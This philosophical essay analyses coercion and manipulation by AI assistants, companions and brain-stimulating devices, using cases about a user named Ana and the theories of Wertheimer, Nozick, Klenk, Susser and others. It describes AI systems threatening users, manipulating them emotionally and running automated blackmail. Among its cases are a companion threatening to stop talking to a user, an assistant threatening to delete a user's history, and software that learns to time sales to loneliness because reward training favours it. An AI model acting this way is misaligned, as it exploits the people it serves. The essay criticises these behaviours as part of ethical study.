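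The company might reply that its terms of service allow it to delete anything at any time. Those terms can affect what Jonas should expect, but they can't fully settle what he is entitled to. If they could, any company could avoid the charge of coercion by adding a clause to its contract. Even if the proposal is a threat, it must also meet Wertheimer's second test to count as coercion. If Jonas could easily live without the memories, it fails that test, and the company has wronged him without coercing him.

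### A headset at work

An employer threatens to fire staff who refuse to wear headsets that estimate their attention from brain signals. Under Wood's formula, whether this coerces a worker depends largely on her chances of finding another job. Someone who supports a family and has no chance of other work may have no acceptable alternative, while a colleague with three job offers has several.

Under Wertheimer's first test, it also matters what an employer may demand. Kiener contrasts a boss who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with one who makes the same threat to obtain sex. Only the second proposal is illegitimate. Requiring an employee to wear a headset could be legitimate or illegitimate. A train company can fairly argue that staying awake is part of a driver's job, although it would still have to show that the device works and that nothing less intrusive would do.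 An advertising agency has a much weaker case for scanning its copywriters, because it can read what they write. Legal limits on emotion recognition at work also affect what employees are entitled to refuse.

The baseline may differ between a new applicant and someone who has worked at the company for ten years. The applicant can treat the headset as one of the terms of a job offer, while the employee already has a job without the headset, and the company proposes to take that job away.

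People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether to call the headsets coercive. The blog post *Workplace Coercion* distinguishes a non-moralised sense, in which an act is coercive because of its form, such as a threat of force, from a moralised sense that includes a judgment that the act is wrong. A union and a manager who disagree about the headsets may be using different senses.

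Demanding a certain level of attention raises a further problem, since attention is only partly under a person's control and the headset's estimate may be wrong. The victim of an ordinary threat can avoid harm by complying, but a worker who loses pay because the software mistook deep thought for daydreaming had no such option. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) argues that when governments score their citizens' behaviour, the constant monitoring and coercion cause psychological harm that outward harmony can hide, and people learn to improve the official measure instead of what it was meant to track. Both points apply to offices, where staff might get very good at looking attentive to a headset.

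### Blackmail that learns

The threat can also come from software that finds its own victims. Russell describes automated, personalised blackmail, in which a system monitors what people say, write or do until it detects something they should not be doing. It then writes to them to extract as much money as possible, or to control their behaviour if the aim is political control or espionage. He expects such systems to improve quickly because he considers money the perfect reward signal for reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and reward. When he suggested to a computer security expert in early 2015 that such blackmail might soon be feasible, the expert said it was already happening. The first widely publicised blackmail bot, Delilah, came to light in July 2016.

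An estimate of the victim's state would help such a system choose the most profitable demand. Suppose exposure would cost her the equivalent of $5,000. She will pay any demand below that if she can raise the money and refuse any demand above it, so the most profitable demand is just under $5,000. The system cannot observe that figure directly, but it can estimate it from how earlier victims responded, and an estimate of how frightened she is would help it get closer. It could also raise the demand in steps and monitor her reactions, which would make the blackmail a closed loop.

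If the victim pays, this meets all of Nozick's conditions, provided that someone or something can count as P. Wertheimer's first test is harder to apply, because the threatened act may be legitimate. Reporting a real crime to the police does not make the criminal worse off than she ought to be. According to Kiener, some philosophers answer that the blackmailer wrongly connects a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. Stephen White's explanation, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a conditional threat makes the victim responsible for whether it is carried out, and she should often not have to bear that responsibility. Both explanations fit Russell's system, which reports people only if they don't pay, regardless of what justice requires.

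### A companion that threatens to leave

White's account also covers emotional blackmail, in which someone threatens to do what he has a right to do. A friend may stop speaking to you for many reasons, but if he threatens to do so unless you stay home tonight, he is using the friendship to control you. A companion chatbot could likewise threaten to stop speaking to a user unless she stays home.

Many of the messages that AI companions might send are not coercive under the usual philosophical definition, which excludes disapproval, wheedling and emotional manipulation. "I'll miss you," for example, is a plea rather than a threat, because a threat must include a consequence that the speaker claims to control, as in "If you go out tonight, I won't talk to you tomorrow." Experiments are needed to determine whether such pleas work.

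A human friend who withdraws may be protecting himself, which is a reason to withdraw even if it affects no one else. A company usually gains nothing from its AI companion's silence, so if it programs the companion to threaten to withdraw, the threat serves only as leverage. If the user has paid for the month, the company would also be withholding something it owes her, which makes the wrong easier to establish than it would be between friends. The threat may be a bluff, because the company has every reason to welcome her back tomorrow. A bluff is deceptive, and it can still coerce her if she believes it.

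One evening's threat still leaves most users with an acceptable alternative, so for them it is wrongful pressure rather than coercion. It is more serious for someone who talks to nobody else, and could be more serious for someone who believes that the companion will suffer if she leaves. Kiener reports a debate about whether moral pressure alone can coerce people, for example when they see no morally acceptable alternative to giving a kidney to a spouse. A user who thinks her companion can suffer might feel similar pressure, and a company could easily encourage that belief.

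### When leaving is no longer acceptable

A service can also keep its users without threatening them. Suppose thousands of people rely on an assistant to manage their moods, write their messages and remember their appointments. After three years, many can't face leaving, even though nobody tells them they must stay.

Read most literally, Wood's formula implies that they are coerced, since they keep paying because they have no acceptable alternative. Wood accepts that coercion does not require a coercer. Marcia Baron, another contributor to the same book, replies that coercion without a coercer is more naturally called force. Her view fits this case better. People with diabetes cannot do without insulin, but a pharmacist who sells it at a fair price does not coerce them. Dependence makes people easy to coerce, but they are coerced only if someone takes advantage of it.

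A provider does that if it waits until users depend on it and then doubles the price, or demands access to their brain data as a condition of continued service. This would meet all of McGregor's conditions if losing the service would seriously harm users. Zimmerman would ask whether the provider had also blocked their way out, for example by preventing them from exporting their records or by designing the product to make them dependent. If it had not, he would call the price rise exploitation. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) also treats coercion, exploitation and domination as separate ways in which a system that claims to assist people can fail them. The distinction affects the remedy, because a limit on prices would not give users a way out if the provider had blocked it.

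Providers can create dependence without intending to. Burr and colleagues suggest that systems rewarded for clicks may learn what users "cannot resist" instead of what they want. They cite data in which people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day and 64% of users regretted their use. Regret doesn't prove addiction, and in 2018 they judged that there was too little evidence to settle whether such services cause it. They also mention a German antitrust case about whether Facebook was using the fear of social isolation to extort agreement to its data terms, or whether users were free to reject them. The answer depends on how much a person would lose by being the only one of her friends not on Facebook.

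*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that relationships with assistants should not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. Some dependence is warranted, such as that of the man who speaks through a brain implant and a chatbot. But the more a person depends on a service, the more power its provider has over them, and the less the provider can rely on their continued agreement as evidence of consent.

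### Whose threshold counts

An alternative that one person finds acceptable may be unbearable to another, or to the same person when she is frightened. Joel Feinberg therefore judged coercion by how unwelcome the threatened consequence is to the person threatened. On his account, a threat to pat someone on the back can coerce her if she is terrified of being patted.

The best argument for this individual threshold is that coercers tailor their threats to the person they are threatening. A system that detects what frightens Ana can use a threat that would seem trivial to almost anyone else. If the law or a company's policy set the threshold only by how an average person would react, the system could keep every threat below it and still leave Ana feeling that she had no choice.

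There are good arguments for a common standard too. Feinberg's view implies that a very tempting offer can be coercive if it creates enough pressure. It also makes honest people coercers by accident, since they can't know everyone's private fears. If companies had to respect each user's threshold, they would have a reason to monitor everyone's fears to estimate it. Their estimates would often be wrong, so users would lose privacy in return for unreliable protection.

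The two standards can be combined. A proposer who knows nothing about a person's unusual fear should be judged by what would leave most people without a reasonable alternative. One who knows about the fear, or uses a system designed to find it, should be judged by how the proposal affects that person. Kiener also points out that the requirements for "coercion" may vary with context. Ana's own situation matters most in deciding whether her agreement is binding, while what the company knew matters more in deciding whether to blame it.

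Fear makes a threatened consequence worse for the person who has it, so a system that discovers a fear can turn a tolerable threat into a coercive one. Exhaustion sometimes has the same effect, as when a tired person can't face another hour on the phone to keep her account open. More often, it leaves her alternatives unchanged but makes it harder for her to think of them. A company that waits to present its new terms until she is too tired to read them is exploiting a weakness in how she decides, which is closer to manipulation than to coercion. Knowing her state also doesn't turn an ordinary offer into a threat. If she can refuse and be no worse off than she was entitled to be, timing the offer to her state may be manipulative, but it is not coercive.

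### Threats that nobody chose

A companion trained to keep conversations going might learn to make threats because they work, even though nobody at the company wrote or requested them. It is then hard to identify a coercer under Nozick's theory. *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, published by E-International Relations, gives a fuller version of his conditions, in which the coercer must know that he is making a threat and intend the other person to realise it. Whether a chatbot knows or intends anything in that sense is disputed, and Kiener reports that almost all theorists require the coercer to be a person or a group of people.

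One response is to define coercion by what happens to the victim. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused". They make it easy to explain why Ana's choice is less free, but not to say whom she can complain about. Harrison notes that a barking dog and a threatening person can both force someone to cross the road, but that only the person wrongs her. *Coercion, Choice, and Constraint*, a 1994 doctoral dissertation, examines the same problem in institutions by asking whether their policies can coerce people when nobody has intentionally threatened them.

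Another response is to blame the software. Burr and colleagues note that it would count as a moral agent under Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's definition, which does not require a mind, but they take no position on whether it is a moral agent. Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that the software has duties. Even if it did, blaming it would do little for its users, since it cannot pay compensation.

The company is the most plausible coercer, and Harrison's dog example helps to show when it becomes one. Suppose a shopkeeper's dog starts barking at customers who try to leave without buying anything. At first this is just bad luck. But if the shopkeeper notices that sales have risen and keeps the dog by the door for that reason, he is using it to threaten people. Similarly, a company adopts its AI companion's threats as its own if it reads complaints about them, sees that fewer users are leaving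 and changes nothing.

Baron argues that someone can manipulate people without intending to, if he means to influence them and is reckless about how he does it. The same seems true of coercion. A company that rewards its software for keeping users, but never checks how the software keeps them, is also to blame because it has taken an obvious risk with their freedom.

### Ana's shared history

Deleting a former user's data is not wrong in itself, and many people who close an account want it deleted. If the assistant had only explained that closing the account would delete its records, and had offered Ana a copy first, it would have given her useful information. In version C, it proposes to erase the history because she doesn't want to lose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant Lamond holds that the distinctive wrong of coercive threats is that they propose an action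 because it is unwelcome.

Version C therefore passes Wertheimer's first test if Ana has a fair claim to keep the history, as she surely does to the parts in her own words. The second test depends on what she would lose. The assistant's records may include years of her private thoughts that exist nowhere else. If she could not reasonably be expected to accept losing them, and she stays for that reason, she has been coerced. The company is responsible if it designed the threat, knew of it or recklessly failed to look for it. If the history is mostly shopping lists, the threat is still wrong, but she can reasonably leave. If she leaves despite a serious threat, the coercion has failed, but the attempt was no less wrong. The company could remove the threat by letting her take a copy of the history when she leaves.

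## When adapting to a person's state becomes manipulation

In version B of Ana's case, the assistant holds back a sales offer until it estimates that she is lonely. Nobody has coerced her, because coercion works on a person's options, and she can refuse the offer and be no worse off. But many people would say that the company has manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz as saying that manipulating someone "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

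That phrase is hard to make precise. Tactics that people commonly call manipulative include charm, nagging, guilt trips, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgment. A definition has to explain what these have in common without condemning every pep talk and love letter. Four cases show where the main definitions differ:

1. The assistant times an offer to Ana's loneliness, as in version B. Nobody has told her that her mood affects when offers arrive.
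2. When Ana is upset, the assistant speaks slowly and softly, because that voice calms her. It is not selling anything.
3. The assistant tells Ana that she seems lonely, that lonely people buy more, and that this is why she is seeing an offer now.
4. A company rewards its assistant for sales. The software learns to present offers when users are sad, although nobody at the company intended this or knows about it.

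### Five definitions

According to one common definition, manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly any everyday tactic works that way, since someone who gives in to nagging has usually thought about it. On a loose reading, manipulation is any influence other than giving reasons, which would include gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview. The calming voice is a problem for both readings. A soft voice can calm Ana without her thinking about it at all, so the case that comes closest to bypassing her reason also seems the least objectionable.

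*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Manipulators usually achieve this by exploiting a weakness in how someone decides, and the practice is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses, but the definition requires neither exploitation nor targeting. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), includes both in its definition of online manipulation.

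An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers can guess roughly why cigarette packets carry gruesome pictures. But if alcohol producers had bribed officials to put the pictures there so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would have been hidden.

The closest real case to version B became public in 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and other activity when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and advertisers could target them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it offered tools for targeting people by mood. It remains unclear whether Facebook engaged in the practice, but Susser and colleagues consider it manipulative beyond doubt, because few teenagers would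 know why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment.

Their definition also requires that the manipulator intend the influence to be hidden and that it actually affect the person's decision. Outsiders can rarely establish what went on in someone's mind, so Susser and colleagues prefer to look for manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This matters for state-adaptive systems because they often estimate a person's state wrongly. If Ana isn't lonely when the offer arrives, the timing may have no effect on her, but the practice is still manipulative.

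Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward, so the patient takes the drug to stay on good terms. This definition fits nagging and peer pressure well, but it doesn't fit version B, where Ana can refuse without any penalty. Most people who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

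In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with unfounded jealousy. Noggle's test was whether the manipulator regarded the state as faulty, while Jason Hanna and others ask whether it really is. Nagging is a problem for Noggle's definition, because a parent who gives in to it need not believe or feel anything faulty. In 2025 Noggle therefore widened the definition from faulty states to mistakes in general, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's better judgment.

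Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. In slightly simpler words, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. he aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method;
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

On Klenk's definition, a manipulator would use his method even if it showed the other person no reasons at all, though he may still care whether she has reasons. A father who tricks his daughter into going to bed may know that she needs the sleep, but he chose the trick because it works and not because it helps her see this. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but he doesn't use the word as a condemnation and suspects that such behaviour is often permissible. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, because a robber wants his victim to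 see that the gun gives her a reason to hand over her wallet.

| Definition | Offer timed to loneliness | Calming voice | Announced pitch | Habit that nobody intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only if taken loosely | Yes if taken loosely, perhaps if taken strictly | Only if taken loosely | Only if taken loosely |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if it affects her decision | No, if she can easily tell why the voice is soft | No | No, because nobody meant to hide anything |
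| Pressure | No | No | Only if it keeps asking | Only if the software learned to nag |
| Trickery | Yes, if it aims to make her want the product more than she has reason to | Only if calm doesn't suit her situation | Yes, on the same condition as the timed offer | Not by Noggle's 1996 standard; possibly by an objective one |
| Careless influence | Yes | Yes, but often permissible | Yes, if the seller picks the moment only because it sells | Yes, if software can have aims or if the company counts as the manipulator |

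### Manipulation in the open

The definitions disagree most about the announced pitch. Susser and colleagues argue that no one can manipulate a person who knows what is going on. In their example, friends parade martinis in front of a martini lover who should not drink. If she cannot resist, they say, her friends have coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has been persuaded by bad reasons. Either way, the decision is hers because she could take her friends' efforts into account.

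Klenk responds with cases of manipulation that is not hidden. In one, Zaire, an expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children, recognises the profit motive and does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, the company would no longer have manipulated Ana once she found out why an offer had appeared, although it had done exactly the same thing. Governments could then try to eliminate manipulation by teaching the public to spot it, without acting against the manipulators.

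Klenk's argument is stronger. Calling an irresistible martini "coercion" stretches the word, since the drinker faces a craving and not a threat, and staying sober is a perfectly acceptable alternative. But knowledge does change a lot. If Ana knows she is seeing the offer because she is lonely, she can close the app and look at it again tomorrow. The announcement protects her to the extent that she can do this, so it does little for someone too lonely to put the offer aside.

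Hidden influence can also improve a decision. In another of Susser and colleagues' examples, a drinker worries about her weight, and her friends post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink, unaware that they planned this. Susser and colleagues call it manipulation because her friends secretly steered her. By Noggle's standards it isn't, because the articles leave her with no faulty beliefs or desires. Susser and colleagues focus on who controls the decision, while Noggle focuses on how well the person thinks. Autonomy involves both, which may be one reason why no definition of manipulation has won general agreement.

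Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects them. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether that feature is a problem. In version B, that feature is the use of Ana's passing loneliness to get a decision from her.

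### Manipulation that nobody intended

If manipulation requires intent, nobody manipulated the sad users in the fourth case, even though the offers reached them at much the same moments as in version B and worked in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses, including dropping the requirement of intent, saying that software manipulates people only in a looser sense, and counting software as manipulative if its designer failed to take enough care. The last is the most useful because, as with threats that nobody chose, it holds the company responsible whatever one thinks about the software's mind.

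However, a company can take care only if it can detect the problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) focuses on manipulation that designers did not intend. It describes this manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explains why each is difficult to measure.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Suppose the sales assistant may show each user one offer a week, and users accept 2% of offers shown at random times but 5% of those shown when they are lonely. Waiting until users are lonely then earns two and a half times as much reward, so training will favour waiting. Researchers can represent this in a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to link the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. If a path runs from the system's decisions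 through Ana's choice to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence her choice. If its messages can also make her lonelier, and lonelier people buy more, it has an incentive to make her lonely.

Whoever draws the diagram has to decide what belongs in it, which is often unclear. People's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, and the software may not use either category. It may have learned only that short messages after eleven at night predict sales, with no representation of loneliness. Manipulative behaviour can also come from sources other than the reward. For example, a language model can pick it up by imitating the novels and arguments in its training data. And a system may have an incentive to manipulate but fail to act on it, for example because it has had too little training.

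Intent is meant to distinguish systems that reliably act on such incentives from those that do so by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. One formal test, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and expected it to turn out at least as well as any of them. To apply the test, researchers need to know what the system expects and values, but many systems, including language models, don't store this information in a form that people can read directly.

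Researchers can instead change the training environment and observe whether the behaviour changes. They might retrain the sales assistant with simulated users who are no more likely to buy when they are lonely than at other times. If the new version no longer waits for users to be lonely, the original probably waited because doing so increased sales. This would be good evidence about why the habit developed, but weaker evidence that the software plans anything when it presents an offer, because training can also produce a fixed habit.

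Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask them, but they may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether the assistant exploited their mood may lead them to say yes. Researchers could test how well users understand the system, though designers don't fully understand these systems either. It is also unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Ana might not know that her earbuds estimate her mood. She might know this but not that the estimate affects sales offers, or she might know both but not how the company trained the software.

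Measuring harm requires a baseline, as judging threats does. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. For Ana, "without it" might mean no offer, an offer at a random time or a different assistant. A comparison with random timing would at least isolate the effect of the timing, which in the example above is three extra sales per hundred offers. But the figures don't show whether those three buyers made a mistake or bought something that helped. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Someone must still decide which influences are bad, because treating every influence as manipulation would count a tutoring program as manipulative for changing what its pupils believe about mathematics.

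### Why exploiting a passing state wrongs someone

Harm cannot fully explain what is wrong with version B. Ana might like what she bought and still resent how the company sold it to her. A better explanation draws on two philosophers whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators don't switch off a person's ability to decide. They use it for their own ends, by interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons. Applied to version B, the argument runs as follows:

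1. Ana tries to make decisions that respond to her own reasons, such as what she needs, what she can afford and what she cares about.
2. Loneliness can make her give some of these reasons more or less weight than she would give them on reflection.
3. The company presents the offer when she is lonely because she is then more likely to misjudge it in the company's favour.
4. The company is therefore using her effort to decide well for its own ends, in a way that depends on that effort going wrong.
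5. Using someone's decision-making in this way wrongs her, unless she has agreed to it or there is a strong enough justification.
6. She has not agreed to it, and extra sales are not a strong enough justification.
7. The company therefore wrongs Ana.

Most of the dispute concerns the fifth premise. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people able to choose, and that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since it is common in courtship. But the premise doesn't require that Ana lose her ability to choose. The company needs her to choose, and it has arranged for her to choose badly. Sophie Gibert objects that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If so, defenders of the argument have to identify that right, and they can do so in the case of an assistant. Someone who lets an assistant monitor her moods so that it can help her has reason to expect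 that the company won't use them against her. A stranger selling flowers outside a bar has given nobody reason to expect this of him, which may be why his timing seems much less serious.

A strong justification, such as protecting someone from harm, can outweigh the wrong of manipulating them, but it doesn't remove that wrong. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her fear to stop her. Many people would think the friend did the right thing, but that he should have used an honest method if one was available.

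### Emotions can track reasons

A defender of version B could reply that loneliness can show Ana that she needs company, just as fear can alert her to danger. If the offer is for a local choir, an evening when she feels lonely may be the best time for her to see it, because she will understand what the choir could do for her. On a busy afternoon, she might wrongly dismiss it.

This is a good objection to any view that equates emotion with error, and it limits the second premise. Loneliness distorts some judgments and improves others. Paying to join a choir may be a sensible response to it, but buying expensive headphones usually isn't. A subscription to an AI companion falls in between, because loneliness is a reason to want one but can also make it seem a better solution than it is.

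The objection doesn't justify a company choosing its timing by sales alone. The choir and the headphones might both sell better to lonely people, and a company couldn't tell from its sales figures which buyers had recognised a need and which had made a mistake. It would need other evidence, such as how many buyers still wanted the product a week later.

### Nudges can give reasons

A nudge changes only how options are presented. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives as examples an organ donation scheme that includes everyone who doesn't opt out, a reminder to see the dentist, and healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Critics object that nudges bypass reasoning. Defenders often agree but say this is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level.

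On its own, that reply is weak. An offer also has to arrive at some time, but it doesn't follow that a company may choose the time when Ana is least able to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another but still may not push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Neil Levy has a better defence. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he denies that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to such reasons, so refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy by depriving them of good reasons. For example, a default setting can work as a recommendation, and it is often reasonable to follow a recommendation from someone who knows more. He had already defended "nudges to reason" in *Nudges in a post-truth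 world*. These make people more responsive to genuine evidence, for instance by presenting it through a source they won't reject out of hand. Geoff Keeling replied that Levy had not shown that these nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy answered that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten it in some uses.

If Levy is right, the way an assistant times its suggestions can give Ana a reason to follow them. If it has often suggested a break when she needed one, she may reasonably take the timing of a suggested purchase as a sign that the purchase would help her now. In version B that conclusion is false, because the company chose the moment for its own benefit, so Ana has reasoned sensibly from misleading evidence. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes the general danger. People can reason well when someone nudges them,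 and designers can therefore rely on them to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

Levy's defence therefore applies to the suggestion of a break but not to the timed offer. It also shows that the second premise is too narrow, because a company can exploit Ana's trust even when loneliness hasn't clouded her judgment, as long as she would draw a different conclusion if she knew how it chose when to make the offer.

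### Considerate people adapt to moods

People constantly adapt to one another's moods. They wait for a good moment to deliver bad news, lower their voices around someone who is upset, and compliment shy guests to put them at ease. Cohen considers much of this manipulation, and he concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad because it helps people get along. If friends may do this, it seems unfair to forbid an AI assistant from doing it.

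The comparison shows that adapting to someone's state is innocent in itself. But a friend who waits until you have slept to tell you about a problem at work chooses a time when you can handle it better. In version B, the company uses the same kind of information to choose a time when Ana is likely to handle the offer worse.

A friend might wait until you are in a good mood before asking to borrow your car. This is mildly manipulative, but most people tolerate it because they know their friend's habits, can say no, and will probably want a favour themselves one day. Ana has much less protection against a company that has tested its timing on thousands of other people, and she can't read the moods of the people who run it. She may also mistake the timing for kindness. Andriella and colleagues point out that people may interpret a robot's personalised behaviour as caring, which can build trust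 but also make them easier to influence. A voice in Ana's earbuds could have a similar effect, even without a body, if it seems to know when she is sad.

### Support or manipulation

Given these objections, an adaptive response manipulates someone if it meets two conditions. First, it relies on her state, or on her trust that the system is responding to that state for her sake, to get a decision that she would reject on reflection. Second, the people responsible for the response intended this or failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. A response supports her if it helps her cope with the state or decide well despite it.

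By this standard, the calming voice is usually support. It becomes manipulation if the company uses it to stop Ana from acting on a feeling she has good reason to have. Suppose she calls to complain that the company has charged her twice. The voice supports her if it helps her explain the problem, but the company manipulates her if it uses the same voice because soothed customers give up on their refunds. It would help if Ana had chosen the voice in the settings, since she would then have agreed to be calmed, though not to lose her refund.

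Xu and colleagues recommend that an emotionally supportive system acknowledge a feeling before offering advice, and help to steady the feeling instead of echoing it at full strength. They also say the system should not claim to be the only one who understands the user, or present one option as the caring one. The last rule is the most relevant to manipulation, because a warm tone can make a recommendation feel like the user's own idea, and she doesn't think to resist when the system doesn't seem to be pushing her.

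Reassurance is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues warn that unlimited reassurance relieves anxiety for a while but increases the demand for it over time. Each message may be supportive, yet the user returns more and more often. If she would not want this on reflection, and the company rewards its software for time spent with users without checking for such patterns, the company is manipulating her. If the company checked carefully but missed the pattern, it has given her bad support without manipulating her. Companies have a financial reason not to look hard. Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that firms that depend on engagement may profit most from the least emotionally resilient users.

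The announced pitch can still be manipulative, because a person can know that someone is exploiting her loneliness and be unable to do much about it. A company that wanted her informed agreement could ask her on an ordinary day whether she wants to see offers when she is lonely. If nobody intended the software to exploit loneliness, the company still manipulates its users if it never checked how the software was making sales. If it finds out and lets the software continue, the manipulation is deliberate.

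Version B is manipulation if the sale depends on Ana's loneliness clouding her judgment, or on her trusting that the assistant chose the moment for her sake. The company could instead use the same estimate to hold offers back until she feels better. Errors in the estimate would then matter much less, since a user the software wrongly classified as lonely would just see the offer a day later.

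## Whether altering the brain directly is worse than influencing with words

In version D of Ana's case, the device changes her mood by stimulating her brain. We can isolate what the stimulation adds by comparing two evenings when she comes home gloomy. On Monday her assistant talks with her for twenty minutes and her gloom lifts. On Tuesday her earbuds pass a weak current through her head, and her gloom lifts just as much and for just as long. Nobody asked her permission on either evening, the methods are equally safe, and the company has the same motive. Did the company wrong her more on Tuesday?

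Real cases are rarely so well matched. Implanting an electrode can injure the brain or cause an infection, and everyone in the debate counts that against it. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs, 2017) points out that even philosophers who think it morally irrelevant how a mind is influenced prefer a low-risk method to a high-risk one with the same effect. The effects usually differ too. A conversation may help Ana realise that she is gloomy because she hates her job, while she learns nothing about the cause from the current. The dispute is about whether anything counts against stimulation once these differences are set aside.

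### The case for a difference

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel defended the distinction between direct and indirect interventions in 2014. They call an intervention indirect if a person perceives it through her senses and her mind then processes it. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by some other route. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* explains that arguments that this distinction matters usually appeal to control. People have most control over influences they consciously perceive, because they can think about them. *Why Means Matter* adds that direct interventions regularly bypass a person's resistance and misappropriate the brain's own mechanisms.

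The argument from control runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a claim to some control over the changes that others make to her mind.
2. If someone speaks to her, she can notice the words, question them and reject them.
3. If someone passes a current through her brain, she can't do any of this.
4. So if she has consented to neither, stimulation leaves her with less control than conversation.
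5. Leaving her with less control is a graver wrong, other things being equal.
6. So stimulation without consent is a graver wrong than conversation with the same effect.

The second premise is the weakest. It is true of an open argument between two alert adults, but indirect influence also includes subliminal images and the soft voice that calms Ana before she has thought about it. In a seminar on what he calls the parity principle, Levy replied to Bublitz and Merkel that an influence that passes through a person's psychology can be just as destructive of her control as a direct one.

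The third premise has exceptions too. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* lists possible objections to influences that don't work through perception: the recipient may be unable to see how they work, keep track of them or resist them. But a prisoner could see a wall colour that subdues aggression without knowing that it affects him, while earbuds could play a tone before each pulse and stop whenever Ana said no.

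The argument therefore supports a generalisation about typical cases, not a rule about every case. Levy rejects even the generalisation. He says the distinction between direct and indirect influence isn't a useful guide, because for the foreseeable future indirect influences will threaten people's autonomy far more often, and far more deeply, than direct ones. The difference in frequency doesn't show that the distinction is a poor guide. People hear thousands of words a day and hardly anyone receives covert brain stimulation, so words could cause most of the harm even if nearly all of them were harmless. Knowing only that a company secretly stimulated a customer's brain is good reason to think it did something wrong, whereas knowing only that it spoke to her is not.

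### A right to mental integrity

Loss of control may explain why Tuesday was worse than Monday, but some philosophers think Tuesday also violated a separate right. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, start from a comparison with the body. If an intruder creeps into your bedroom and injects you with a little sterile saline while you sleep, he does something worse than enter your room, even if you never notice any effect. A right to bodily integrity would explain why. They develop the case for a similar legal right to mental integrity, which would protect people against certain kinds of significant interference with their minds without consent, but they don't commit themselves to recognising it.

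In one argument, Douglas and Forsberg compare two baristas. One slips a mild antidepressant into the coffee of a regular customer who seems sad, which lifts his mood for a few hours. The other slips a mild asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who seems wheezy, which helps him breathe for a few hours. Both interfere with the customer's body to a similar degree, but Douglas and Forsberg find the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. Even if it is worse only because a change of mood can affect what the customer decides that day, as a sceptic might say, that is still an objection to interfering with his mind.

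In another of their cases, your housemate notices that your leg is sore after a half-marathon. She sneaks into your room and holds magnets just above your scalp, and the pain fades for several days. She never touches you, so a right to bodily integrity may not cover what she did. Sneaking into your room is part of the wrong, but using the magnets would still seem wrong if she had done it behind your chair at breakfast.

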